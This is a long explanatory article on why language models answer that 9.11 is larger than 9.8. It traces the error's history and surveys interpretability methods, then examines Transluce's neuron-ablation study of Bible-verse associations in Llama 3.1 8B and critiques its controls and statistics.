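# How irrelevant learned associations disturb number comparison and arithmetic in language models

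## The 9.11 error and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of writing. It answers a question by producing one short piece of text after another, each a likely continuation of what came before. These models now solve olympiad problems in mathematics, but in 2024 many of them got a primary-school question wrong, answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

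Writing a zero at the end of a decimal does not change its value, so 9.8 equals 9.80, which is 0.69 more than 9.11. The same mistake is possible with 9.9 and 9.11, or 13.8 and 13.11. In each pair, the whole-number parts match, but the smaller number has more digits after the decimal point, and those digits form the larger integer when read alone.

The string 9.11 also appears in text as a date, a Bible verse and a version number. One proposed explanation for the error is that what a model has learned about these uses may interfere with the arithmetic.

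### How the error became known

Public attention to the 9.11 error began in July 2024 with an online vote on the Chinese television singing contest *Singer 2024*. Sun Nan received 13.8% and Chanté Moore 13.11%, and some viewers claimed that Moore had the larger share. One commenter suggested asking an AI. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, the chatbots Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and Baixiaoying (from Baichuan) first gave the wrong answer, then corrected themselves when the user led them through the problem step by step. Alibaba's Qwen ran Python code to find the answer. The question spread further after Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI posted about it on X. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang (2024), in *Large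 language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reports that eight of 12 popular models answered incorrectly.

These were mostly single questions typed into chat windows, and the reports conflict. The Star reports that ByteDance's Doubao answered correctly, with an example about dollars, while TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists Doubao among the chatbots that got it wrong. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on another. In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that began that July, one user reported on August 20 that the error was fixed in GPT-4o, but the next user got it again. By November the example was familiar enough that *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) opened with it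 when introducing a benchmark of basic number skills.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no systematic test of this pattern on recent models, only a good test of number comparison in general and informal trials of the famous pairs.

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports a general test of number comparison, in which eight models had to pick the largest or smallest number from lists of two to five decimals. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy ranged from 95.8% (Qwen3 235B) to 100% (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro). With long written reasoning, every model that offered it reached at least 99.2%. Kreitner and colleagues call such tasks effectively solved, which seems a little generous because on a related task, choosing the interval in which a number falls, Llama 4 Maverick scored 76% and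 DeepSeek v3.1 without reasoning scored 81.4%. They also drew their numbers at random and scored them together, so if pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 are rare in the set, a model could miss most of them and lose only a few points.

The error persisted into 2025 in subtraction problems. Just after OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* reported that the model failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. The GPT-5 product used a router to send each question to a "thinking" or a "non-thinking" mode, and users complained that it often chose the non-thinking mode. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user ran the equation 50 times on each version. The chat version, which does no reasoning before it replies, got 4 right. GPT-5 with reasoning at its minimal setting got 47 right, and the two smaller GPT-5 models each got all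 50. One user's test is weak evidence about models in general, but the difference between 4 and 47 is far too large to be chance.

*GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, a post from the United Nations University, reports that GPT-5 in Microsoft 365 gave −0.21 as the solution of 10.9 = x + 10.11, where the correct answer is 0.79. A negative x would require 10.11 to be larger than 10.9, so the subtraction error reflects the mistaken ordering of the two numbers. The system answered correctly in another mode, where it wrote and ran Python.

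Writing out the reasoning often corrects the error, provided that it includes the right step. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) shows OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview rewriting 9.8 as 9.80 and answering correctly. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, takes the same step when comparing 8.9 with 8.11. But *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints a reply in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also reasoning in writing, compares the whole parts, finds them equal, and then picks 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8. All three are single printed examples, and the last is used as a contrast to a model with access to tools.

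For 2026, there are two undated polls by the AI vendor Opper. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, 41 of 48 votes went to 9.9 rather than 9.11, including those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seven wrong votes came mostly from older or smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 Nano, but one came from the fairly recent GLM 4.7 Flash. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 were all correct. Each model answered once, with a short explanation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still presents the error as typical of state-of-the-art models but gives no score for it, and the polls count against that claim.

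A correct answer on 9.9 and 9.11 is weak evidence that a model can compare other pairs, such as 47.6 and 47.13 in the middle of a spreadsheet. The 9.11 question has circulated widely online since 2024, and a model may have learned it as a puzzle. Claude Fable 5 added to its answer that the common mistake is to treat the figures like version numbers, which suggests that it recognized the question.

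### Where 9.11 does come after 9.8

In several ordinary kinds of writing, 9.11 properly follows 9.8.

| Use of the string | 9.8 | 9.11 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | nine and eight tenths | nine and eleven hundredths | 9.8 is larger |
| Date, month first | September 8 | September 11 | 9.11 is later |
| Date, day first | August 9 | November 9 | 9.11 is later |
| Chapter and verse | Matthew 9:8 | Matthew 9:11 | 9.11 is later |
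| Software version | version 9, update 8 | version 9, update 11 | 9.11 is later |
| Section number | chapter 9, section 8 | chapter 9, section 11 | 9.11 is later |

In *9.9 vs 9.11*, a blog post from the maker of a model-testing tool, Liang (2025) considers reading the two figures as version numbers or as chapters and verses, and concludes that the question has no single answer without context. That is fair for "which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?" but less so for "which number is larger?", because the word "number" should make it clear that the comparison is numerical.

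A model might carry several of these orderings at once because it is trained to predict the next piece of text in documents of every kind, and these documents order the same strings differently. In a list of software releases, 9.10 and 9.11 come after 9.9. In a column of measurements sorted by size, 9.11 comes before 9.8. A model predicts best if it learns both orderings and uses the surrounding words to select one. A bare question contains few such words, so the wrong ordering may stay partly active alongside the right one, and the answer then depends on which is stronger. A learned association is a link of this kind between a string and a context, such as the link between 9.11 and September 11.

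Some observations fit this explanation. TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi gave the right answer once users added "in terms of numerical value". In 2025, Liang found the reverse failure when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 to the question of which *version* is bigger and explained its answer with decimals. Both observations are weak evidence because they rest on only a handful of prompts, and a follow-up from the user also hints that the first answer was wrong.

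A model could also say that 9.11 is greater than 9.8 because it treats the digits after the point as a whole number, and 11 is greater than 8. This reading involves no dates or verses, but it gives the same order as every row of the table after the first, so the wrong answer alone is not enough to identify the cause. Telling the explanations apart requires examining the model's computation, as the research lab Transluce did with Llama 3.1 8B in 2024.

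### From tokens to an answer

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads or writes as single units, so the model receives "9.11" as a series of tokens rather than as a quantity. Ni gives a common split of 9.11 into the three tokens "9", "." and "11". Other tokenizers cut numbers into single digits, including Gemini 2.5's, as Kreitner and colleagues note. The example below assumes the three-token split, in which 9.8 becomes "9", "." and "8".

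The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of the prompt can include information about the earlier "8" and "11". The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already at each position, so the final vector is a sum of many contributions.

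From that final vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it has already written "9" and "." as the start of its answer. Now the choice is between "8" and "11", and one quantity sums it up:

d = score of "8" − score of "11"

The probability of "8" is e^d times that of "11". At d = 1 the correct token is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and at d = −1 the ratio is reversed. A rival ordering that pushes d below zero makes the model more likely to write 9.11 than 9.8, even if evidence for the right answer is also present.

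Each token the model writes is added to the input for the next step, so written reasoning can change the answer. Once the model has written "9.80", attention can draw on "80" instead of "8", and 80 is larger than 11 even when the digits after the decimal point are read as whole numbers.

### Tools for looking inside

The neuron, one unit in a feed-forward layer, is the smallest part that researchers usually examine. At each token it has a single activation, a number that depends on the incoming vector. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the running total. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the passages on which its activation is highest and describe what they have in common. A neuron whose activation is highest on "Matthew 9:11" and "John 3:16" would get the label "Bible verses". Such a label may be incomplete, because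 many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The verse neuron might also be active on clock times or on something researchers haven't checked for.

For this reason many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, and it may be a single neuron or a direction across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find features. It is a second network, which takes a vector x of activations from the model, turns it into a long list f of feature values, and rebuilds x from that list. Its training keeps two quantities small together:

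(error in rebuilding x) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The second term penalizes having many features active at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the method works, it splits the vector at "9.11" into a few interpretable features, perhaps one for decimals and another for software releases. People or other models still have to label the features, with the same risk of a wrong label.

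Attribution estimates how much a component contributed to a particular output token. In an invented example, d is −0.4, so "11" is ahead, and a verse neuron has an activation of 2. Each unit of activation favours "11" over "8" by 0.3, so the neuron's direct contribution to d is −0.6. This is only an estimate, because later layers also process the neuron's output and may strengthen or cancel its effect.

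Ablation checks the estimate by setting the neuron's activation to zero, or to another fixed value such as its average, and running the model again. If the rest of the model doesn't change in response, setting the activation to zero raises d from −0.4 to 0.2 and the answer changes to 9.8. Steering is more general and raises or lowers chosen activations while the model runs. Halving the verse neuron's activation would raise d only to −0.1, so the answer would still be 9.11. Also raising a feature for decimals might make d positive.

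Activation patching needs two runs. In one, the model compares 9.8 with 9.11 and fails, and in the other it compares 9.80 with 9.11 and succeeds. Both prompts have the same number of tokens under the split above, so their positions line up. The researcher copies the activations of one component from the successful run into the failing one and measures d. If d turns positive, that component carries at least part of the difference between the runs. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where in the model the difference is carried.

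A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations without changing the model. For example, they might collect the activation vectors for thousands of pairs of decimals, then fit a linear regression to predict each number's size or a logistic classifier to predict which number is larger. They would then test the probe on pairs not used for fitting. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses both kinds. A successful probe on 9.8 and 9.11 would show that the correct order can be read from the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information when it chooses between "8" and "11" requires an intervention such as ablation or patching.

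## Switching off Bible-verse and date neurons in Llama 3.1

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, released Monitor when it launched in October 2024. The interface shows which neurons are active while a model answers a question and lets the user switch them off. Transluce's write-up of Monitor used the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 as a test case and introduced the idea that Bible verses and dates cause the error.

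The study used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model tuned to follow instructions. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, and outside researchers need these to read or change its neurons. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same mistake, but their weights are not public, so the researchers could not have run the same experiment on them.

### A written description for every neuron

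Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. That is too many for people to inspect one by one, so in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had other language models describe them. Monitor searches the database of these descriptions.

In this model, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the vector that reaches it, u and v, and combines them:

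activation = SiLU(u) × v, where SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^−u)

SiLU(u) is close to u when u is large and positive, and close to zero when u is very negative. Because v can have either sign, the activation can be positive or negative, and different kinds of text may produce each. One neuron's activation was most strongly negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound, in the Pacific Northwest, and most strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". Choi and colleagues therefore described each neuron twice, once for each sign.

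The researchers first cut a public collection of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages into short excerpts and ran them through Llama. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the most extreme activations. An "explainer" model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that they had trained for the job, read 10 to 20 of these excerpts and proposed a description in plain English. It did this 25 times for each direction of each neuron.

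A third model, the "simulator", helped choose among the 25. It reads a description and excerpts that the explainer has not seen, then predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. For one neuron, an early candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86 and would go into the database.

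On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who could revise each attempt after seeing its score. The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, which might have raised their scores. But the automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, 0.38 against 0.34, when Choi and colleagues used a larger Llama model without that training as the simulator. Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

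A correlation of 0.61 is good for an automatic method, but it leaves more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained. The descriptions are also based mainly on the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, and Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. So "a Bible-verse neuron" here means a neuron whose description mentions Bible verses.

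### From September 11 to Bible verses

Monitor can rank neurons by activation, or how strongly they respond to the text. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the top-ranked neurons included ones for the September 11 attacks and for gravity. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, and 9.8 metres per second squared is the acceleration of a falling object near the Earth's surface.

A neuron can be very active without having much effect on the answer, though. Monitor's other ranking uses attribution, which takes that effect into account:

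attribution = activation × gradient of log p

Here p is the probability of the output token that the user wants to explain, such as the "11" in a wrong answer. The gradient measures how quickly log p rises as the neuron's activation rises. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how far log p would fall if the activation dropped to zero.

The invented verse neuron from earlier has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation lowers d, the score of "8" minus that of "11", by 0.3. At this activation, d is −0.4. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "11" is about 0.60 and that of "8" is about 0.40. The gradient of the log probability of "11" with respect to the activation is then 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the neuron's attribution is 2 × 0.12 = 0.24.

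Setting the activation to zero would raise d to 0.2 and lower the probability of "11" to about 0.45, a fall of 0.29 in its logarithm. The estimate of 0.24 is a little low because the gradient changes as the activation changes. But estimating takes much less computation than ablation, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all 458,752 neurons, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

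Suppose another neuron, which responds to gravity, has an activation of 6 but lowers d by only 0.01 per unit. It would rank above the verse neuron by activation, but its attribution would be about 0.02, a tenth of the verse neuron's.

Transluce ranked the neurons by attribution and found Bible verses among the concepts associated with them. This counts in favour of the method, because few people would think of scripture when asked why a chatbot gets decimals wrong. September 11 is a much more obvious guess from the string 9.11.

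A list of hundreds of neuron descriptions, many of them overlapping, is still hard to read. Monitor therefore includes a tool that Transluce calls an AI linter, after the programs that flag suspicious lines in code. It groups neurons with related descriptions into clusters, so the user sees one heading for Bible verses instead of dozens of entries about chapters, gospels and psalms. The clusters are suggestions of where to look, and Choi and colleagues say the linter sometimes fails to find informative ones.

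### Switching off 500 neurons at a time

To test a suggestion, the user types a phrase such as "Bible verses". Monitor searches the database for the neurons whose descriptions best match the phrase. In Transluce's experiment, it set the activations of the top 500 to zero. The rest of the network runs as before, without retraining.

The 500 neurons switched off are about 0.1% of the total, or roughly one in 900. That is a small fraction of the model, but much more than a single "verse neuron". The method also selects 500 neurons for every phrase, regardless of how many are closely related to the subject. If only 100 neurons were closely related to Bible verses, the other 400 would be the next-best matches.

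Monitor's database covers only neurons in the feed-forward layers, not attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* reports that researchers later repaired the same error in those heads.

The procedure works on other questions too, at least in single trials. In a comment on Transluce's launch letter, a user describes asking Llama how many *r*s there are in "berry". The model answered zero. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and after the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The commenter noted that this resembles the 9.11 case, because in both a string in the question has a second, unrelated use. One corrected answer could easily be luck, and Transluce needed many more questions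 to find out whether its repair of the decimal error worked in general. Transluce (2024) released the code for both Monitor and the neuron descriptions under an open-source licence.

### The test on 1,280 questions

In the wider test, Transluce asked Llama to compare pairs of numbers of the form X.Y and X.Z, with X from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. This gave 320 pairs, such as 9.8 and 9.11 or 3.6 and 3.12. Transluce put each pair into two question templates, in both orders, for a total of 1,280 questions.

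X.Y is the larger number in every pair because its decimal part is at least 0.6, while the other number's is at most 0.13. Swapping the order matters because models often favour the first option. A model that always chose the first number would get exactly half the questions right.

With all its neurons active, Llama answered 55% of the comparisons correctly, which is close to chance. It would have scored 0% if it had always treated the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, because 10 to 13 are all larger than 6 to 9. It therefore failed less consistently than the famous example suggests.

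Transluce also tried single-digit values of Z, which give pairs such as 9.8 and 9.3, and Llama got 100% of these right. So it could understand the questions and compare decimals of equal length, but it made errors when one number had a second digit after the point.

The results with neurons switched off are below, converted from percentages to numbers of questions. Each count could be off by about six because the published percentages are rounded.

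| Neurons switched off | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 704 | 576 | |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | 691–730 | 550–589 | −13 to +26 |
| Concepts that Monitor surfaced | 55–76% | 704–973 | 307–576 | 0 to +269 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 973 | 307 | +269 |
| Combined set, as given in the text | 77% | 986 | 294 | +282 |
| Combined set, as given in the figure | 79% | 1,011 | 269 | +307 |

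The comparison with random neurons shows that it mattered which neurons Transluce switched off. Switching off any neurons may change some of a model's answers, and when the model is right only 55% of the time, some of those changes will be improvements. But switching off random neurons never raised accuracy above 57%, whereas switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised it to 76%, a difference of more than 240 questions.

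The effect also depended on which concept the neurons belonged to. Switching off the neurons for the weakest concept that Monitor surfaced left accuracy at 55%, where it had started. A concept could therefore appear in the interface and have a plausible link to the numbers without contributing to Llama's errors across the test.

Bible verses had the largest effect of any single concept, but they account for only part of the error. The ablation reduced Llama's wrong answers from 576 to 307, a drop of 47%. It may have corrected more than the net 269 answers, because switching off neurons can also spoil answers that were right before. Despite this large improvement, Llama still got nearly one in four questions wrong, a poor result on questions that a schoolchild could answer.

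Ablating the combined set did slightly better, with an accuracy of 77% in the write-up's text but 79% in its chart, a difference of about 26 questions. Adding the other concepts to Bible verses corrected only about 13 more questions using the lower figure, or about 38 using the higher one. The results for random neurons vary by three percentage points, so even the larger gain is hard to distinguish from noise. The combined ablation removed about half of the original errors (49% or 53%), and most of that reduction came from the Bible-verse neurons.

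Transluce left September 11 out of this wider test. That association is with the string 9.11, which appears in only 16 of the 1,280 questions (four values of Y, in two templates and two orders). Correcting all 16 would have raised the overall score by at most 1.25 percentage points. The association might still contribute to the error on the well-known pair 9.8 and 9.11, but it cannot explain why Llama also fails on 3.6 and 3.12.

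### Why verses and dates could reverse the answer

Transluce proposes that Llama partly treats 9.8 and 9.11 as Bible verses or dates, and 9.11 comes after 9.8 in both. If the model takes "bigger" to mean "later in the sequence", either reading makes 9.11 bigger.

The link between "bigger" and "later" is the least obvious step, but it is reasonable. Larger numbers come later in counting, page numbers, years and numbered lists. A model trained on such text could well learn similar computations for size and position. The verse neurons would then contribute to the model choosing 9.11 as the larger number, and switching them off would make it follow decimal order more often.

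The explanation fits the results for pairs of different lengths. When both numbers have one digit after the point, the order of verses agrees with the order of decimals: 9:3 comes before 9:8, and 9.3 is smaller than 9.8. An active verse neuron would then do no harm, and Llama was in fact right every time. The two orders conflict only when Z has two digits, which is where the errors appeared. (Reading the digits after the point as a whole number makes the same prediction, so this result cannot decide between the two explanations.)

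Bible verses are also a more plausible explanation than gravity or September 11 for errors across the whole test. The association with gravity involves only the string 9.8 and doesn't place it before or after 9.11. In Genesis, for example, each of the first 20 chapters has at least 16 verses, so each of the 320 pairs corresponds to two real verses, and the one that matches X.Z always comes later.

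Fewer of the test questions can be read as dates than as verses. If the month comes first, X can be at most 12, which leaves 768 of the 1,280 questions. If the day comes first, every value of X works, but Z = 13 does not because there is no thirteenth month, so 960 questions remain. This could explain a larger effect for verses than for dates, although how often each appeared in Llama's training data, and in what notation, would also matter.

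Software releases follow the same order as Bible verses, and so do American rock-climbing grades, in which a 5.11 route is harder than a 5.9. Llama could have learned the wrong order from any of these sources, or from several at once. If it learned from several, switching off one would correct only some of the errors, as happened with Bible verses. Allowing for several sources also makes the explanation harder to refute, because someone could attribute any remaining errors to an association that nobody has yet switched off.

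Some separate evidence suggests that Llama represents verse references as a distinct kind of text. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features from many models, lists a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same Llama model. One automatic label describes the feature as responding to the numbers and colons in chapter-and-verse citations. Another is "lists and sequences", which would fit Transluce's explanation even better, since Transluce proposes that the model mistakenly treats decimals as positions in a sequence. A second feature from that autoencoder has a label that mentions verse references such as "1:16".

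Both features come from layer 11 activations, while Monitor works with individual neurons, so the features are partly independent evidence that the model has learned the format of Bible references. They only weakly support the rest of the explanation, because their labels describe references written with a colon and the question about 9.8 and 9.11 uses a decimal point.

Transluce's own experiment is much better evidence. The Bible-verse hypothesis came from the question about 9.8 and 9.11, but only four of the 1,280 questions in the wider test use that pair. The improvement therefore extended to hundreds of comparisons that had not prompted the hypothesis, including many with whole parts other than 9.

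## What the ablation results can and cannot show

Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when Transluce switched off the Bible-verse neurons. This shows that biblical associations caused the errors only if three assumptions hold, all of them open to doubt: that the higher score reflects better comparison of numbers, that the gain came from what these neurons respond to rather than just how active they were, and that the neurons' descriptions are accurate.

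### Distraction and polysemantic neurons

Transluce gives two other explanations for its result. One is that too many active concepts distract the model. When Llama processes 9.8 and 9.11, neurons for verses, dates, gravity and the September 11 attacks all add to the vector from which it computes its answer, and together they might mask a weak numerical signal. If so, it would not matter that verses run in the opposite order to the decimals, and switching off any sufficiently active irrelevant concept would help.

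The published figures count somewhat against the view that these concepts interfere only by adding noise. Switching off the weakest concept had no effect, and switching off the other concepts along with Bible verses helped little more than switching off Bible verses alone, even though it removed more distractions. Llama also got every comparison right when both numbers had one digit after the point, although 9.3 and 9.8 look as much like Bible verses as 9.8 and 9.11 do. Those comparisons may be easier, however, so the numerical signal could be strong enough to outweigh the noise. A better test would be to switch off concepts that are just as active on these questions but imply no order, such as gravity.

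The other reading is that the neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a neuron is active on any two numbers joined by a punctuation mark and helps the model treat the second as a whole number. If its highest activations happen to be on scripture, its description will mention Bible verses. Switching it off would then correct decimal comparisons even though the Bible had nothing to do with the error. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found similar sharing in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, where some neurons work on both addition and months. The accuracy figures are not evidence against this reading, because it and the verse explanation predict the same result for every question in the test.

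Transluce also warns that the repair may overfit to the examples used to find the concepts. The wider test partly addresses this, but its 1,280 questions all have the same form and use only 16 combinations of decimal parts. A repair could therefore work on these questions and still fail to compare 9.3 and 9.25 correctly.

### A possible bias towards the shorter decimal

Chance can't explain the gain. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error is

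√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/1,280) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 21.

Because Llama answered the same questions before and after the ablation, a better calculation uses the answers that changed. McNemar's test takes b, the number of answers that went from wrong to right, and c, the number that went from right to wrong, and computes

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

The accuracies give only the difference, b − c = 269, but b can't be more than the 576 original errors, so c is at most 307 and b + c at most 883. z is therefore at least 9, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as significant. The four versions of each pair are not really independent, but even counting them as a single observation would only halve z to about 4.5.

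A real change in the answers is not necessarily an improvement in comparing numbers, however. In every one of the 1,280 questions, the right answer is the number with one digit after the point. If the ablation simply made Llama more inclined to choose the shorter decimal, the score would rise just the same. Swapping the order of the two numbers doesn't guard against this. (This objection is an inference from the design of the test, as are the objections below to the choice of control neurons. No published re-analysis seems to have checked them.)

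A fairly small bias would be enough to produce the whole gain. Suppose that d, again the score of the right continuation minus that of the wrong one, follows a bell curve across questions with standard deviation s. The average d is then 0.13s above zero at 55% accuracy and 0.71s above zero at 76%. Adding 0.58s to d on every question would therefore raise accuracy from 55% to 76% without making Llama any more sensitive to which number is larger.

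Such a shift could easily come from neurons that respond to strings like 9.11. They might make "11" a likelier thing to write after "9." whatever the question, so that switching them off makes it less likely whatever the question. Other questions about similar numbers would separate this from a real repair:

| Question | Right answer | Answer by verse order | Answer by a bias towards the shorter decimal |
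|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11? | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| Which is smaller, 9.8 or 9.11? | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.85? | 9.85 | 9.85 | 9.8 |
| Which is larger, 9.3 or 9.8? | 9.8 | 9.8 | No preference |

The clearest of these tests is to ask Llama for the smaller number. If the neurons encode the order of verses, switching them off should improve Llama's accuracy whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller number. If switching them off only makes "11" less likely, Llama should get better at picking the larger number and worse at picking the smaller.

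Results for the pair 9.8 and 9.85 are harder to interpret. Verse order agrees with decimal order there, so the verse neurons may help the model answer correctly, and removing them could slightly lower accuracy even if Transluce's explanation is correct. A large drop would still suggest a bias.

Reporting the average of d alongside accuracy would also help, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an extreme case. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, got 0% of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the average log probability of the right answer, −7.44, could still rise or fall. For Llama, the values of d before and after the ablation would show whether every question had shifted by about the same amount, as we would expect from a bias.

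### Why random neurons are a weak control

Switching off random neurons left accuracy between 54% and 57%. This is strong evidence for the importance of the verse neurons only if the random neurons were about as active. Many neurons may be close to zero on any given question, and setting those neurons to zero has little effect.

In an invented example, each of 500 neurons raises or lowers d by 0.01 per unit of activation, with the direction chosen at random for each neuron. If their activations are around 2, each neuron contributes about 0.02, and switching off all 500 typically changes d by 0.02 × √500, or about 0.45. If their activations are around 0.02, the typical change is only 0.0045. The test questions are nearly identical except for their digits, so switching off a given set of active neurons would tend to move d in the same direction on most of them. For half of such sets, that direction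 would be towards the shorter decimal, which is always the right answer, so switching them off would look like a repair.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a general problem with ablation. Removing neurons with large activations tends to affect the model's output, no matter what those neurons represent.

A fair control would therefore remove as much as the verse ablation does. Switching off a set of neurons removes the vector

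r = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ,

where a is each neuron's activation and w its output vector. In a study of sparse autoencoder features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds control sets by adding other features in random order until the length of the vector they remove is close to that of the set under test. For Monitor, the matching would have to be done layer by layer on the decimal questions themselves.

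Some effects survive stricter controls of this sort. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to a single token with control features matched for activation size at the same positions. Removing the single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the lowest activations. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested neurons that earlier work had linked to false answers. Suppressing seven to nine of them lowered accuracy significantly (McNemar's test), while suppressing random neurons from the same layers did not. The verse neurons might well pass such controls too, but Transluce's comparison with random neurons doesn't show that they would.

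The number of random control sets also matters, because researchers who draw only a few could miss the most damaging ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports that the effects of random sets have a long tail, because a few sets happen to include neurons that the model depends on heavily. If the set under test does more damage than all N random sets, the smallest p-value researchers can claim is 1/(N + 1). This is 0.09 with ten sets and 0.003 with the 320 that *Calibrated concept profiles* uses. At the end of training, half of the 16 neuron sets studied there did more damage than all 320 random sets.

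Monitor selected the 500 verse neurons by their descriptions, so most of them could be inactive on a question about decimals. Switching off only a few dozen might then produce the entire gain. Switching the neurons off in batches, from highest attribution to lowest, would show how many matter. If the number is small, researchers could examine each neuron's activations themselves instead of relying on automatic descriptions.

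### What the label "Bible verses" covers

Even with a perfect control, the experiment would show only that neurons found with the phrase "Bible verses" contribute to the error. Concluding that associations with the Bible contribute to it also requires the descriptions of those neurons to be accurate.

A description's score mostly measures how well it predicts a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues chose between candidate descriptions using the 20 held-out excerpts that activated the neuron most, plus five random ones. But a neuron may affect an answer at a much lower activation. The researchers report that neurons with high attribution sometimes had activations outside the top range, on kinds of text that the descriptions might not cover. So a neuron whose highest activations fit the label "Bible verses" may be doing something else when Llama compares decimals.

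The five random excerpts are unlikely to reveal a second role that a neuron plays only rarely. Suppose that a "Bible verse" neuron also responds to decimals, and that one excerpt in 1,000 contains decimals that activate it. The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the score would almost never reflect the neuron's response to decimals.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make a similar argument about an earlier scoring method, which used five top excerpts and five random ones. If a neuron is active only on "2000", the description "years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong, but it will usually still get a perfect score because few random excerpts mention 2001.

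They then tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They sampled 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and built new sentences for each. The neuron activated on 64% of the sentences that fitted its description, but only 50% of the sentences that activated it fitted the description. Within this group, a higher score did not mean a better description, as the correlation between the score and their own measure of accuracy was −0.1.

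Huang and colleagues also ran a more demanding causal test than ablation. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of supposed year neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by measuring which activations rose on the relevant tokens. They found no single neuron on any task that could change the answer as predicted.

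Transluce improved on this earlier work by using descriptions from a model trained to write them and by switching off hundreds of neurons together. Its verse neurons also had a far larger effect than random ones, so the earlier finding that descriptions are no better than chance doesn't directly apply. But Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons changed the answer in the way their descriptions implied, which switching neurons off doesn't test. An equivalent test would take the verse neurons' activations from a question about which of two verses comes later and copy them into a decimal comparison that Llama gets right. If the neurons represent verse order, this should make some of Llama's answers wrong.

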